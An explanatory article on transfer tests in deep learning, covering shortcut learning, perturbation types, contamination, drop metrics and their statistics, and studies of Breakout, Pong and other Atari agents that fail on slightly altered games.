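# Transfer tests: what small changes to the input reveal about deep learning

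## What a transfer test is and what it is meant to show

A transfer test gives a trained computer system a slightly changed version of the task it learned, to find out whether it learned the task itself or only something that happened to accompany it in training. For example, a program that has mastered a video game might play the same game with one object moved, and a program that answers questions about a text might get the same text with one sentence added. People usually handle such changes easily, so a program that fails because of them has probably learned something other than what people would infer from its high scores.

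Researchers run these tests mostly on neural networks. A neural network is a large mathematical function that turns an input (the pixels of an image, the words of a question) into an output (a label, an answer, a joystick movement). It consists of layers of simple units, each of which computes a number from the numbers in the layer before it. The strengths of the connections between units determine the result, and training sets those strengths. To train a network to read handwritten digits, engineers give it many thousands of images with the correct labels, and an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the connections so that the output comes a little closer to the label. People don't write the rule for recognizing a 3. The network's rule is contained in millions of numbers that no one can simply read off, so researchers rely heavily on testing how it responds to different inputs. "Deep learning" means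 training networks with many layers, and the number of layers is the network's depth.

### Why the ordinary test misses shortcuts

The usual check is a held-out test, in which engineers set aside a random part of the data before training and score the network on it afterwards. This catches a network that has only memorised its training examples. But because the split is random, both parts come from the same source (they are "in-distribution" with respect to each other), so any accidental pattern in the training data also appears in the test data.

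In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a small three-layer network on a toy task, telling pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on held-out pictures with the same layout. When the positions no longer matched the categories, its accuracy fell to chance, because it had learned to use position instead of shape. At least three rules fit the training data equally well: classifying by shape, by position, or by the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller). People would classify by shape because that is what they mean by "star", but nothing in the data favoured that rule over the others.

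From cases like this Geirhos and colleagues take their definition. A shortcut is a decision rule that works on in-distribution test data and fails on out-of-distribution data, meaning data from a systematically different source. That separates it from overfitting, where the rule already fails on the held-out test, and from the intended solution, which works on both. Wen, Qian and colleagues (2022), in *Fighting Fire with Fire*, put the same idea in symbols. Write $L$ for a network's average error (its "loss"), $\theta^*$ for the intended solution and $\theta_s$ for the shortcut. Then

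$$L_{in}(\theta_s) \approx L_{in}(\theta^*) \quad \text{but} \quad L_{out}(\theta_s) \gg L_{out}(\theta^*).$$

Their examples are less artificial than stars and moons. An image classifier recognises cows on grass but misses cows elsewhere, because grass was a good enough cue in training. A driving network trained on recordings of human drivers learns to predict that the next action will be the same as the previous one, because drivers rarely do anything abruptly. It gets excellent scores on recorded drives, but on the road it may never move the car again after a stop.

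The definition leaves open which out-of-distribution data to use, and the choice matters a lot. In *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?*, Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) took question-answering models trained on one dataset and ranked them by their scores on each of five other datasets and, separately, by how far their accuracy fell on questions where known shortcuts did not help. For two of the five datasets, the ranking barely agreed with the shortcut ranking (correlations of 0.25 and 0.09, where 1 is perfect agreement). The ordinary in-distribution test agreed better, at 0.70. One reason is that the other datasets contained the same shortcuts. Testing on different data is therefore a poor substitute for changing one known thing and leaving the rest alone. Such a controlled change is called a perturbation, and "transfer test" here means a test built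 from perturbations.

### Marcus's argument

The name "transfer test" comes from *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal* (2018) by Gary Marcus, a psychologist at New York University. The paper lists ten challenges for the deep learning of its day, one of which is that deep learning "thus far" is shallow and transfers poorly.

Marcus's argument starts with the word "deep", which refers to a network's many layers and doesn't imply conceptual depth. He doubts that the networks of the time could represent abstract concepts such as justice, and suggests that even "ball" or "opponent" might be beyond them. His main example is DeepMind's Atari-playing agent, which used deep reinforcement learning (training a multi-layer network by reward to choose actions). In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock bricks out of a wall, and a good strategy is to dig a tunnel through the wall so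 that the ball bounces around behind it. According to the caption of a widely shared video, the system "realizes" after 240 minutes of training that tunnelling is the best technique. Marcus replies that the system has no idea what a tunnel or a wall is, and has learned what to do in a narrow set of heavily practised situations.

The evidence for that reply is the transfer tests, which Marcus thinks show that the solutions are "extremely superficial". Marcus's two main examples are a Breakout agent that failed when other researchers moved the paddle or put a wall in the middle of the screen, and reading-comprehension systems whose accuracy dropped steeply when a distracting sentence was added to the passage.

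Marcus calls the mistake in the video caption "overattribution", a term he borrows from animal psychology. It means crediting a system with a concept that its behaviour does not require. Geirhos and colleagues give the example of rats that ran a maze in a way that seemed to show fine colour vision, although rats see colour poorly. The rats were telling the paints apart by smell, and the ability vanished once the experimenters controlled for odour. This was also a transfer test, and it is strong evidence that the rats were not relying on colour, because removing the smell would not hinder an animal that could really see the colours.

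Marcus's inference depends on the same condition. Failure on a changed task is evidence that a system lacks the concept only if the change would be minor for a system that had it. Whether a change is minor in this sense depends on the kind of change.

### Three kinds of perturbation

A **meaning-preserving perturbation** changes the input but not the correct answer or the way to reach it. The usual ones are typos, rewordings and irrelevant additions. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) require that an edit neither change the expected answer nor remove information needed to find it. They had a language model judge samples of the edits, and three human annotators also checked samples of the riskiest ones. In 99.8% of the judged cases, the edit kept all the crucial information. Across six multiple-choice benchmarks, the most damaging word-level edit lowered Claude Opus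 4.5's score by an average of 6.5 percentage points and that of GPT-5, running with minimal reasoning, by 9.3. Paraphrases lowered Claude's score by only 0.4 points and GPT-5's by 5.7.

A failure of this sort shows that the output depends on something that should not matter. The model may still have the skill, just as someone who gets a sum wrong in a noisy room may still be able to add. Akimitsu (2026), in *Wrong and More Confident*, gave 38 language models sixty graduate-level microeconomics problems, with and without an irrelevant passage, typically 37 words long. The passage lowered accuracy by 12.3 points, and 37 of the 38 models did worse with it. But the passage is designed to look relevant, and it might mislead graduate students too. We would need a human baseline, the scores of people on the same two versions, to know whether the weakness is peculiar to machines.

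An **answer-changing perturbation** is a small edit that changes the correct answer. Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, wrote such edits by hand for ten language datasets. For example, a true caption about two dogs facing each other becomes false when "two" is changed to "three". The edit leaves almost every cue that a shortcut could use, so a system that relies on a shortcut will tend to repeat the old answer. Performance fell by up to 25% on some of the datasets. A system that fails on these edits reacts too little to changes in the input, whereas one that fails on meaning-preserving edits reacts too much.

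The result of a transfer test can depend on whether the change to the input also changes the correct answer. *MemoReason* (2026) replaced the real people and places in documents with fictitious ones and asked nine models to reason about the contents. All nine did significantly worse on questions whose answers changed with the replacement, but only three did significantly worse on questions whose answers stayed the same. A test with only unchanged answers would have missed most of the models' reliance on what they already knew.

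An edit that changes the answer can also make a question harder, which makes a drop in score harder to interpret. Gardner and colleagues added reasoning steps to some of their reading questions, and part of the drop on those may be due to the added difficulty. They also point out that their tests have only negative predictive power. A failure shows that a system's rule is wrong near some example, but a pass cannot confirm that the rule is right, because nobody can try every possible edit. This limit applies to all transfer tests.

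A **simplification** is a change that makes the task easier for people. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) define it as a change after which people keep or improve their score. They used simplifications because earlier studies had mostly tested game-playing agents on harder variants, and a drop on a harder variant proves little when people's scores would drop too. If an agent fails at a road-crossing game after all the cars have stopped, extra difficulty can't explain the failure. Unfamiliarity still could, because the agent has never seen a screen with stationary cars, while people have often seen parked ones.

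These kinds overlap. For *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025), human writers made minimal edits to famous logic puzzles so that the solution became trivial and, ideally, the answer changed too. They also had to check that large models still gave the old, wrong answer, and start again if not. This procedure is good for collecting failures but gives a poor estimate of how common they are. Gardner and colleagues kept models out of the editing process to avoid a related problem, a test set shaped by the quirks of particular models.

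### Contamination

A model can also score high on the original task because its training data contained the test questions or their answers, which is called contamination. SWE-bench Verified, for example, is a benchmark of 500 programming problems from public code repositories. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that every frontier model OpenAI tested could reproduce, for at least some problems, either the original programmer's fix or details of the problem statement word for word. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark.

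A remembered answer is like a shortcut that works for only one question. It fails once an edit changes the answer, so answer-changing edits are a natural way to look for contamination. They are less good at ruling it out. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the training data of Olmo 3, a language model with public training data, for "semantic duplicates", which are items that pose essentially the same problem as a test question in different words. They found at least one for 76% of the problems in one programming benchmark and for every problem in another. None of the standard filters they tried removed more than 6.5% of the duplicates. When they trained models on such duplicates at a realistic rate, scores on a reasoning benchmark rose by 10 to 11 points even on questions that had no duplicate in the training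 data, while related benchmarks mostly did not improve.

A transfer test that only changes the names and numbers in a benchmark question produces something close to a semantic duplicate of the original. If the training data contain many such variants, a system can do well on both versions, and the small drop in its score is little evidence of how it would handle a substantially different kind of problem.

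### Measuring the drop

The simplest measure of a performance drop is the difference in accuracy, in percentage points. The other common one is the performance drop rate, which Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *PromptRobust*, used to compare tasks with different starting scores:

$$\text{drop rate} = 1 - \frac{\text{accuracy on the perturbed task}}{\text{accuracy on the original task}}$$

A negative drop rate means that the system improved. If accuracy falls from 90% to 81%, the loss is 9 points and the drop rate is 1 − 81/90, or 10%. But errors rise from 10 in a hundred to 19, so anyone who has to correct them has nearly twice the work. A fall from 30% to 21% is also 9 points, but the drop rate is 30% and errors grow by only about an eighth. All of these figures are correct, and a headline writer can pick whichever sounds best. The drop rate also depends on which accuracy is used as the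 denominator. Akimitsu describes the 12.3-point loss as about a quarter of the models' mean accuracy, but that mean includes the versions with the red herring. Measured against the clean versions alone (58.7%), the drop rate is 21%.

Ackerman, Rabinovich and colleagues (2024) point out some odd properties of the drop rate in *A Novel Metric for Measuring the Robustness of Large Language Models*. A fall from 0.8 to 0.1 gives a drop rate of 87.5%, while the reverse change gives −700%, so a few improvements can dominate an average taken question by question. If the original score is zero and the perturbed one is not, the rate is undefined. They propose a symmetric alternative from statistics, Cohen's $h$, which is the difference between $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$ for the two accuracies. For the fall from 90% to 81%, it is −0.26. No formula, though, can correct for a low original score, which leaves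 a model little room to fall. On a set of factual questions in their experiments, Flan-T5-XXL scored 13% both before and after the perturbations, while Llama 3 went from 37% to 33%.

A drop in accuracy can also be due to chance. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives the standard error of an accuracy $p$ on $n$ independent questions as $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. For 90% on 100 questions that is 3 points, so the usual 95% interval runs from about 84% to 96%. For 81% it is 3.9 points. If the two versions of the test used unrelated questions, the standard error of the difference would be $\sqrt{3^2 + 3.9^2}$, or 4.9 points, and a 9-point drop would just miss the conventional threshold for significance.

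Transfer tests can do better than that, because each perturbed question is paired with an original. Miller recommends comparing two models question by question when they take the same test, and the same method works for one model taking two versions of a test. Suppose that on the perturbed version of a 100-question test, a model misses 10 questions it had answered correctly and correctly answers 1 it had missed. The standard error of the 9-point drop is then 3.2 points, and the drop is clearly real. If the model instead loses 18 questions and gains 9, the drop is the same size but the standard error is 5.1 points, and much of the movement looks like noise. These estimates are rough for small tests, and *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues against such normal-curve error bars with fewer than a few hundred questions.

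Answers to variants of the same problem are not independent, so fifty variants provide less evidence than fifty separate problems. Miller found that allowing for related questions made the standard error on one reading benchmark three times larger. Akimitsu had 45,402 scored answers, and treating each as independent would put the standard error of the drop near half a point. But the answers came from only sixty problems and 38 models. Accounting for this raises the standard error to 2.7 points, so the 12.3-point drop is still more than four standard errors from zero.

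## Breakout with the paddle moved

The wall in Breakout has six rows of coloured bricks, and each brick the ball hits disappears and earns points. The player slides the paddle left and right along the bottom of the screen. The ball rebounds from the paddle and from the top and sides of the screen. A ball that gets past the paddle is lost, and the game ends when the player has lost five.

Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues at DeepMind tested their deep Q-network (DQN) on 49 Atari games, including Breakout, in *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning* (2015). DQN received only the screen images, the score and the number of available actions. It learned to estimate how many points would follow each action, and it usually took the action with the highest estimate. With the same settings for every game, it reached more than 75% of a professional games tester's score on 29 of the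 49, and Breakout was among its best games.

Mnih and colleagues gave the tunnel the agent dug at the side of the wall as an example of a "relatively long-term strategy". In *From Pixels to Actions*, team members Kumaran and Hassabis (2015) called such strategies "surprisingly far-sighted". Both descriptions are milder than the "realizes" in the video caption that Marcus objects to, but "far-sighted" still suggests a plan.

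A player can dig a tunnel without planning to. Anyone who keeps sending the ball to the same spot will eventually make a hole there, and training will strengthen the habit because a burst of points follows. In the ordinary game, an agent with this habit may look exactly like one that aims for a tunnel.

### How A3C turns pixels into actions

The transfer test that Marcus cites used a later DeepMind agent, Asynchronous Advantage Actor-Critic (A3C), which Mnih, Badia and colleagues introduced in *Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2016). A3C averaged 552 points on Breakout after one day of training and 682 after four, compared with 304 for DQN.

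A3C's input is a stack of four recent screen images, each shrunk to 84 by 84 pixels. The network's first layer passes 16 small filters over the images, and each filter responds to some local pattern, such as an edge. A second layer has 32 filters that respond to combinations of those patterns. A third layer of 256 units draws on the whole screen. The network uses these units to compute a probability for each action and, separately, an estimate of the points still to come (the "value"). The agent picks an action at random according to the probabilities.

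Training starts from random connections and therefore from more or less random play. After every five actions, the algorithm compares what happened with what the network had estimated. For the first of the five actions, the difference (the "advantage") is

$$A = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \dots + \gamma^4 r_{t+4} + \gamma^5 V(s_{t+5}) - V(s_t).$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, $V(s)$ is the estimated value of screen $s$, and $\gamma = 0.99$ makes later points count slightly less. Suppose the estimate is 10 points, the ball immediately hits a one-point brick, and five steps later the estimate is 10.2. The advantage is 1 + 0.951 × 10.2 − 10, or about 0.7. Because this is positive, the algorithm adjusts the network's connections to make the chosen action more probable on similar screens; if it were negative, the algorithm would make the action less probable. Sixteen copies of the agent play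 at once and update one shared network.

Nothing in this procedure refers to a ball or a paddle. The network may learn to represent them, but only so far as this raises its score on the training screens. In ordinary Breakout the paddle is always at the same height, so a rule that works only at that height scores as high as a general one. The toy network that sorted stars from moons by their position was in the same situation.

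### How a Schema Network plans

In *Schema Networks* (2017), Kansky, Silver and colleagues at the Californian AI company Vicarious compared A3C with their own system, which separates learning how the game works from deciding what to do.

A Schema Network takes as input a list of small pieces of objects rather than pixels. Each piece has a position and a label for whether it belongs to a brick, a wall, the paddle or the ball. The network uses recorded play to learn "schemas", which are if-then rules for predicting the next moment. One schema might be that if a piece belongs to the paddle and the action is "left", the piece will move one position left. Another might be that hitting a brick with the ball gives a reward. Several schemas can predict the same event, so the network can represent different causes of it. If no schema predicts that an object will move, the network predicts that it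 will stay where it is.

The learning algorithm looks for a set of rules $W$ that makes the following quantity small:

$$\frac{1}{D}\,|y - f_W(X)|_1 + C\,|W|_1$$

$X$ describes each piece and its neighbours at one moment, $y$ records what was true at the next, and $f_W(X)$ is what the rules predict. The first term is the share of the $D$ predictions that are wrong. The second counts the conditions in the rules, and $C$ sets the penalty for each, so extra conditions are kept only if they improve the predictions enough to offset the penalty. Finding the best set of rules is feasible only in very small environments, so the algorithm adds one rule at a time. It finds a rule that produces no false positives and correctly predicts as many events as possible, removes the conditions that the rule doesn't need, and moves on to the events that no rule yet predicts.

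To play, the network first runs its rules forward to find which rewards look reachable within a limited number of steps. It picks the soonest one and searches backwards for a sequence of actions that would produce it. If it finds none, it tries the next reward. It then looks for ways to avoid penalties, such as the one for losing the ball, without giving up the chosen reward. The network never learns fixed responses to particular screens, so it has none to unlearn when the layout changes.

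The schemas describe neighbouring pieces by their relative positions, and the same schema applies anywhere on the screen. A rule about the ball hitting the paddle therefore holds at every paddle height. Kansky and colleagues built this property into the system, which did not have to learn it from the data.

### The four variations

Kansky and colleagues trained A3C on 200,000 frames of their version of standard Breakout. They trained Schema Networks on 100,000 frames of a smaller version, so for these even the standard game was new. Then they tested both zero-shot, with no further training, on four variations:

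- **Offset paddle:** the paddle is a few pixels higher.
- **Middle wall:** a wall in the middle of the screen forces the player to aim around it.
- **Random target:** a group of bricks vanishes when the ball hits any of them and reappears in a random place.
- **Juggling:** there are no bricks, and the player has to keep three balls in play.

The researchers ran A3C once with the image alone and once with added information about the objects. The table gives average scores per game, with standard deviations.

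| Game | A3C, image only | A3C, image and objects | Schema Networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | not given | not given | 36.33 ± 6.17 |
| Offset paddle | 0.60 ± 20.05 | 11.10 ± 17.44 | 41.42 ± 6.29 |
| Middle wall | 9.55 ± 17.44 | 8.00 ± 14.61 | 35.22 ± 12.23 |
| Random target | 6.83 ± 5.02 | 6.88 ± 6.19 | 21.38 ± 5.02 |
| Juggling | −39.35 ± 14.57 | −17.52 ± 17.39 | −0.11 ± 0.34 |

Scores can be negative because the player loses points for losing a ball. In the juggling game the player can't gain points, so −0.11 is close to perfect play.

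The Schema Networks clearly did better than A3C, but how far A3C fell is unclear because its score on the unmodified game is missing. Kansky and colleagues explain that A3C trained on that game and so has no zero-shot score for it, but an ordinary score would have been enough to calculate the drop. An agent that scores 11 with the paddle raised may have fallen from 40, or it may never have scored much higher than 11.

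The second possibility is plausible, because 200,000 frames is very little training. In the 2016 paper that introduced A3C, Mnih and colleagues counted training in units of four million frames. The Vicarious game may be quicker to learn than Atari's, so the frame counts are not strictly comparable. But Kansky and colleagues observe that A3C settled on a good solution less reliably than their own system did, even in the small version of the game.

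Kansky and colleagues trained each system five times and averaged all five runs for Schema Networks but only the best two for A3C. This favoured A3C, so it can't have produced Schema Networks' lead. The wide spread in scores is a bigger problem. Kansky and colleagues point out that their system leads by more than one standard deviation in every variation, though in the juggling game the lead is 17.41 points and the deviation 17.39. But the standard deviation measures how much scores vary between single games, and is a poor guide to how uncertain the average is. To estimate that uncertainty, we would need the number of games and, above all, more than two runs of A3C, since results can differ a lot between training runs.

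The Schema Network also had object labels, which the experimenters supplied. To make the comparison fairer, they gave one version of A3C much the same information as 34 extra layers in its input image. This raised its score with the offset paddle and in the juggling game but made little difference in the other two variants, so access to the labels can't fully explain the Schema Network's advantage. Still, A3C had to learn to use the extra layers in 200,000 frames, while a Schema Network is built on the assumption that the world is made of labelled objects.

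Kansky and colleagues write that people have no trouble with such variations, but they did not test any people. Their claim is hard to doubt for the raised paddle. But most people who had only played with one ball would find it hard to keep three in the air, and the middle wall and the moving target call for deliberate aim that ordinary Breakout rewards less. The raised paddle is the fairest of the four tests, and also the one where a Schema Network's built-in assumptions help most directly.

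### Bricks that cost points

Kansky and colleagues also tested whether the systems had learned what causes rewards. In this version of the game, bricks of six colours gave a point and bricks of two colours took one away. During training, the bad bricks appeared at random positions and made up a third of the wall. In the test, all the good bricks were in one half of the wall and all the bad ones in the other, so a player who knew what each colour did should aim for the good half.

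Schema Networks averaged 5.77 ± 4.30, A3C with object information 1.55 ± 6.41, and A3C with the image alone −3.80 ± 7.55. Here both systems had trained until their scores stopped improving, which removes one of the doubts about the main experiment. The gap is also smaller than in that experiment, and the better version of A3C is within one standard deviation of Schema Networks.

A3C may have shown no preference for either half because it never learned to aim, even if it knew which colours were good. With good and bad bricks mixed at random, the average brick is worth about a third of a point, so an agent that returns the ball without aiming still does well in training. With the bricks sorted into halves, the same behaviour scores roughly zero, which is about what A3C got. A3C may instead never have learned which colours were good, and the test doesn't show which explanation is right.

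Kansky and colleagues acknowledge that Schema Networks worked in a simplified world with no randomness and no uncertainty about which objects were where. Marcus concedes in a footnote that the networks apparently lack the generality of DeepMind's system, which learned dozens of different games from the screen.

### A fully trained agent and a stray rectangle

Gamrian and Goldberg (2019), in *Transfer Learning for Related Reinforcement Learning Tasks via Image-to-Image Translation*, provided the missing baseline. They trained A3C on Breakout until it scored over 400 points, then changed only the look of the background. The four variations added a brick-sized rectangle, a square that moved from time to time, green lines, and diagonal stripes. None of these changes affected the ball, but the agent's best score on any variation was 3.

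This is much stronger evidence than the Vicarious table, because the agent had certainly learned the original game and the changes did not alter the rules or the best way to play.

The usual remedy is fine-tuning, which means continuing to train the old network on the new task. Gamrian and Goldberg tried several versions, each for 60 million frames. At best, fine-tuning took as long as training a new network from scratch, and sometimes the old training interfered with learning the new task. With the added rectangle, new networks reliably passed 300 points, while the pretrained ones struggled to reach 200 in the same time.

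They then left the agent alone and changed its input. A separate network learned to redraw each frame of the altered game as a frame of the original, without the stripes or the rectangle. The agent played from these redrawn frames with no further training. Starting from an agent that scored 302 on the original game, they got these results:

| Change to the background | Score on the altered screen | Score on the redrawn screen |
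|---|---|---|
| Fixed rectangle | 3 | 362 |
| Moving square | 0 | 300 |
| Green lines | 2 | 300 |
| Diagonals | 0 | 338 |

The result slightly overstates how well the method works, because Gamrian and Goldberg used the game score to choose among versions of the redrawing network. It does show that the agent's way of playing still worked but depended on screens that looked like the training screens. But this isn't evidence that the agent had a robust concept of a ball or a paddle, because a successfully redrawn screen looks like the ordinary game.

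### New angles and unfinished tunnels

Some other changes did much less harm. Tosch, Clary and colleagues (2019), in *TOYBOX*, rebuilt Breakout and two other Atari games so that a researcher can pause play, move objects and let an agent continue. They trained an agent on Breakout for 50 million steps with a method called PPO. In one test, they launched the ball at 72 different angles, most of which the agent had probably never seen at the start of a game. The agent coped with most of the 72 angles, although its scores varied a lot.

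The agent failed when the ball started out horizontally, but a person would have failed too, because the game has no gravity and the ball bounces from side to side forever. More strangely, it also failed after some vertical launches. It hit the ball with the exact centre of the paddle every time, which sent the ball straight up and down the middle of the screen without making any progress, where a person would soon have tried something else.

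Tosch and colleagues also tested the tunnel claim. They took a full wall and removed every brick but one from a single column, so that hitting the remaining brick would complete a tunnel. They repeated this with each brick in the wall as the remaining one and measured how long the agent took to hit it. If the agent had learned to build tunnels, it should aim for the gap wherever the gap is, and they expected the times to be roughly symmetrical across the wall. The agent was quick when the brick was in one column near the centre, somewhat slower when it was in the next column or was one of a few bricks at the upper left, and about equally slow for all the rest. When they watched the agent play, they saw it send the ball to the same places whatever the wall looked like.

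That is what we would expect from a habit that happens to produce tunnels. The test used only one agent, of a different kind from the DQN in the 2015 video, and some of its walls would rarely occur in ordinary play, such as a column with only its lowest brick left. But proponents of the tunnel story had no comparable test to support it, only a recording of the DQN playing the game it had trained on.

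### The game's own variations

Atari shipped Breakout with 24 versions of the game, counting the basic one. Rusu, Flennerhag and colleagues (2022), in *Probing Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning without Task Engineering*, used all of them, which meant that no researcher had picked the changes to make an agent look good or bad. They trained an improved descendant of DQN on the basic game for 200 million steps and tested it on the other 23. For comparison, they trained a specialist on each version for just as long. They also fine-tuned the basic-game agent on each version for 10 million steps and trained fresh networks for the same 10 million. The agent scored 264.6 on the basic game, and four of the other versions show the range of results:

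| Version | Zero-shot | Fine-tuned | Fresh network | Specialist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paddle a quarter narrower | 86.1 | 198.1 | 14.4 | 155.8 |
| Invisible bricks | 22.0 | 70.0 | 6.1 | 247.0 |
| Ball passes through bricks | 316.5 | 385.4 | 202.9 | 386.3 |
| One wall, against the clock | 116.9 | 112.0 | 82.4 | 71.9 |

With no extra training, the agent scored more than half as much as the specialist on 19 of the 23 versions, although some of the specialists were poor. Fine-tuning beat training a fresh network for the same amount of time on 22 of the 23, the opposite of what Gamrian and Goldberg had found. Several differences between the studies could explain this. Rusu and colleagues used another algorithm, searched for good fine-tuning settings for each version, and added some randomness to the agent's actions. Their versions also reuse the original game's graphics, whereas the network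 in the other study had never seen a diagonal stripe.

The version with invisible bricks is the most informative. The ball and paddle look the same, and a player who keeps returning the ball will still break bricks. The specialist did almost as well as on the visible wall, so this version isn't much harder for this kind of agent to learn. But the score of the agent trained on the basic game fell from 264.6 points to 22.0. Its control of the paddle must have depended on seeing the wall, even though the wall has little to do with catching the ball.

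Rusu and colleagues also tested every specialist on every other version and found that transfer was asymmetric. The basic-game agent scored 219 on the version that combines a narrow paddle, invisible bricks and a ball that passes through them, but the specialist in that version scored 3.4 on the basic game. Training on a version that people find harder did not prepare this agent for the easier one.

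### Which part of Marcus's reading survives

Marcus was right about overattribution. Nothing in these agents' behaviour requires a concept of a wall or a tunnel, and their collapse when a decorative rectangle was added is hard to explain if they had a robust one. But the experiment he relied on was too weak to establish this, and better evidence came only later. The experiment compared a lightly trained A3C with a rival system, gave no baseline score, and did not involve DQN, the agent in the video.

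His broader statement, that the solutions of deep reinforcement learning are often extremely superficial, is fair as long as "often" is not read as "always", because minor changes did not reliably make these agents fail. Their skill carried over to new ball angles and to most of Atari's own variations. It broke down when the screen's appearance changed in ways that people would hardly notice or could easily work around.

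Each agent had practised only one version of the game. None of these studies trained an agent with the paddle at several heights and then tested it at a new one. If an agent passed that test, it would suggest that the earlier agents failed with the raised paddle because their training data was too narrow. If it didn't, that would be evidence against the method itself.

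## Atari games made easier for human players

Some of the Breakout variations, such as juggling three balls, were harder than the game the agents had practised, so low scores on them are ambiguous. Simplified games avoid this problem, provided that people do at least as well on them as on the original.

### A shortcut in Pong

In Pong, two paddles on opposite sides of the screen hit a ball back and forth. Each miss gives the other side a point, and the first to 21 wins, so the final margin lies between −21 and 21. The game controls the opponent's paddle, moving it down when the ball is below it and up when the ball is above it, so this paddle is usually at about the same height as the ball.

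In Pong, an agent has to move its paddle to the height where the ball will arrive. It could predict that height from the ball or from the opponent's paddle, which is much bigger and whose position gives almost the same information. Both methods earn about the same points in ordinary Pong, so the reward does little to favour using the ball, as people would.

*HackAtari* (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2024) modified Pong to distinguish agents that follow the ball from agents that follow the opponent's paddle. In the "lazy enemy" version, the opponent plays normally until it hits the ball, then keeps its paddle still until the agent returns it. This should make the game slightly easier for people, because the opponent gets into position later. An agent that follows the ball does no worse, but one that follows the opponent's paddle now aims for the height where the opponent last hit the ball.

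Agents trained with PPO, the method behind the Breakout agent in the tunnel test, averaged 16.0 in ordinary Pong and −12.6 against the lazy opponent. Random play scored −20.1. Members of the same group had already found that Pong agents stop catching the ball when the opponent is invisible, even though the ball is still visible. Agents that trained against the lazy opponent from the start reached 18.1, so the network can learn to play without the shortcut, but ordinary Pong doesn't require it to.

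Saliency maps, the usual tool for seeing what a network relies on, would not have revealed the problem. They estimate how strongly each pixel influences the network's output. For the Pong agents, the maps highlighted the ball and both paddles, which is where a good player would look. But the maps show only that the ball matters, not how the network uses it. An agent could use the ball to time its move and the opponent's paddle to decide where to go, and its map might look much the same.

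Saliency maps are more useful when researchers check them by changing the game. Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, measured how much of the saliency fell on each object in Breakout for agents trained with four methods. The bricks got about 60% of it in agents trained with DQN and its relative QR-DQN, but only about 20% with PPO and A2C. A transfer test confirmed that the maps had identified the fragile agents. When the researchers recoloured the bricks, the DQN and QR-DQN agents lost nearly all of their score, while the PPO and A2C agents lost almost nothing. Recolouring the score display and the wall above the bricks, a similar number of pixels, hurt none of them.

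### Agents with 39 days of practice

The source code of the Atari games is not public, so HackAtari changes a game by overwriting values in the console's memory while the game runs. In Freeway, where the player guides a chicken across a busy road, memory cells 33 to 43 control how the cars move and cells 77 to 86 hold their colours. In Pong, cells 21 and 50 both hold the height of the opponent's paddle. Overwriting cell 21 moves the paddle, but overwriting cell 50 has no effect because the game immediately replaces the value.

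Blüml and colleagues (2025) used this method to test six kinds of deep reinforcement learning agent on 17 games. The agents had trained only on the original games, for 200 million frames, or about 39 days of play at the console's 60 frames a second. The table shows scores for three of the agents and for the people in the accompanying human study. In IMPALA, many copies of an agent play at once and send their experience to a central learner. Each entry gives the score on the original game followed by the score on the changed one, leaving out the highest and lowest quarter of results.

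| Game and change | DQN | PPO | IMPALA | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong, lazy opponent | 19 → −15 | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 | −15 → −12 |
| Freeway, all cars stopped | 27 → 0 | 31 → 8 | 33 → 35 | 18 → 36 |
| Breakout, paddle and ball red | 123 → 4 | 391 → 4 | 303 → 76 | 8 → 10 |
| Space Invaders, shields moved 3 pixels | 4,173 → 475 | 1,406 → 1,158 | 11,514 → 8,252 | 238 → 287 |
| Frostbite, ice blocks lined up and still | 5,431 → 198 | 301 → 9 | 281 → 0 | 1,373 → 7,540 |
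| Kangaroo, no monkeys or coconuts | 9,669 → 19 | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 | 460 → 2,431 |
| Ms. Pac-Man, different maze | 4,232 → 602 | 7,225 → 357 | 3,652 → 631 | 997 → 674 |

DQN's result on Space Invaders is the hardest to excuse, because people often don't notice that the shields, which protect the player from enemy fire, have moved. Shifting the shields by one pixel cut DQN's score to 1,314, and shifting them by three pixels cut it to 475. PPO scored slightly higher than normal after the one-pixel shift and lost less than a fifth of its score after the three-pixel shift.

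An agent's score can also depend on details unrelated to the game's rules. Blüml and colleagues stopped the cars in Freeway in more than one way. In the version in the table, IMPALA scored 35 and PPO 8. In another, which apparently parks the cars at the edge of the screen, IMPALA scored 11 and PPO 39. Crossing is trivial for a person in both versions, but each agent scored much lower in one of them, so neither had a general rule for crossing a road with stationary cars. The higher-scoring agent also changed between versions, which is a good reason not to rank agents by a single variation.

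To compare games with different scoring, Blüml and colleagues measured each score from the level of random play:

$$\text{change} = \frac{(M' - R') - (M - R)}{|M - R|}$$

$M$ and $M'$ are the player's scores on the original and changed games, and $R$ and $R'$ are the corresponding scores for random play. A change of −100% means the player now scores the same as random play. In Pong, random play scores about −20.6 in both versions, so PPO's fall from 18 to −15 is a change of −85%.

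By this measure, IMPALA, the most robust of the deep agents, lost more than half of its performance on 10 of the 15 games in the human study. Its raw score also fell by more than half on nine of them. On the tenth, Bowling with only two pins standing, its raw score rose from 45 to 62, but this counts as a fall because random play scores about 90 on that version.

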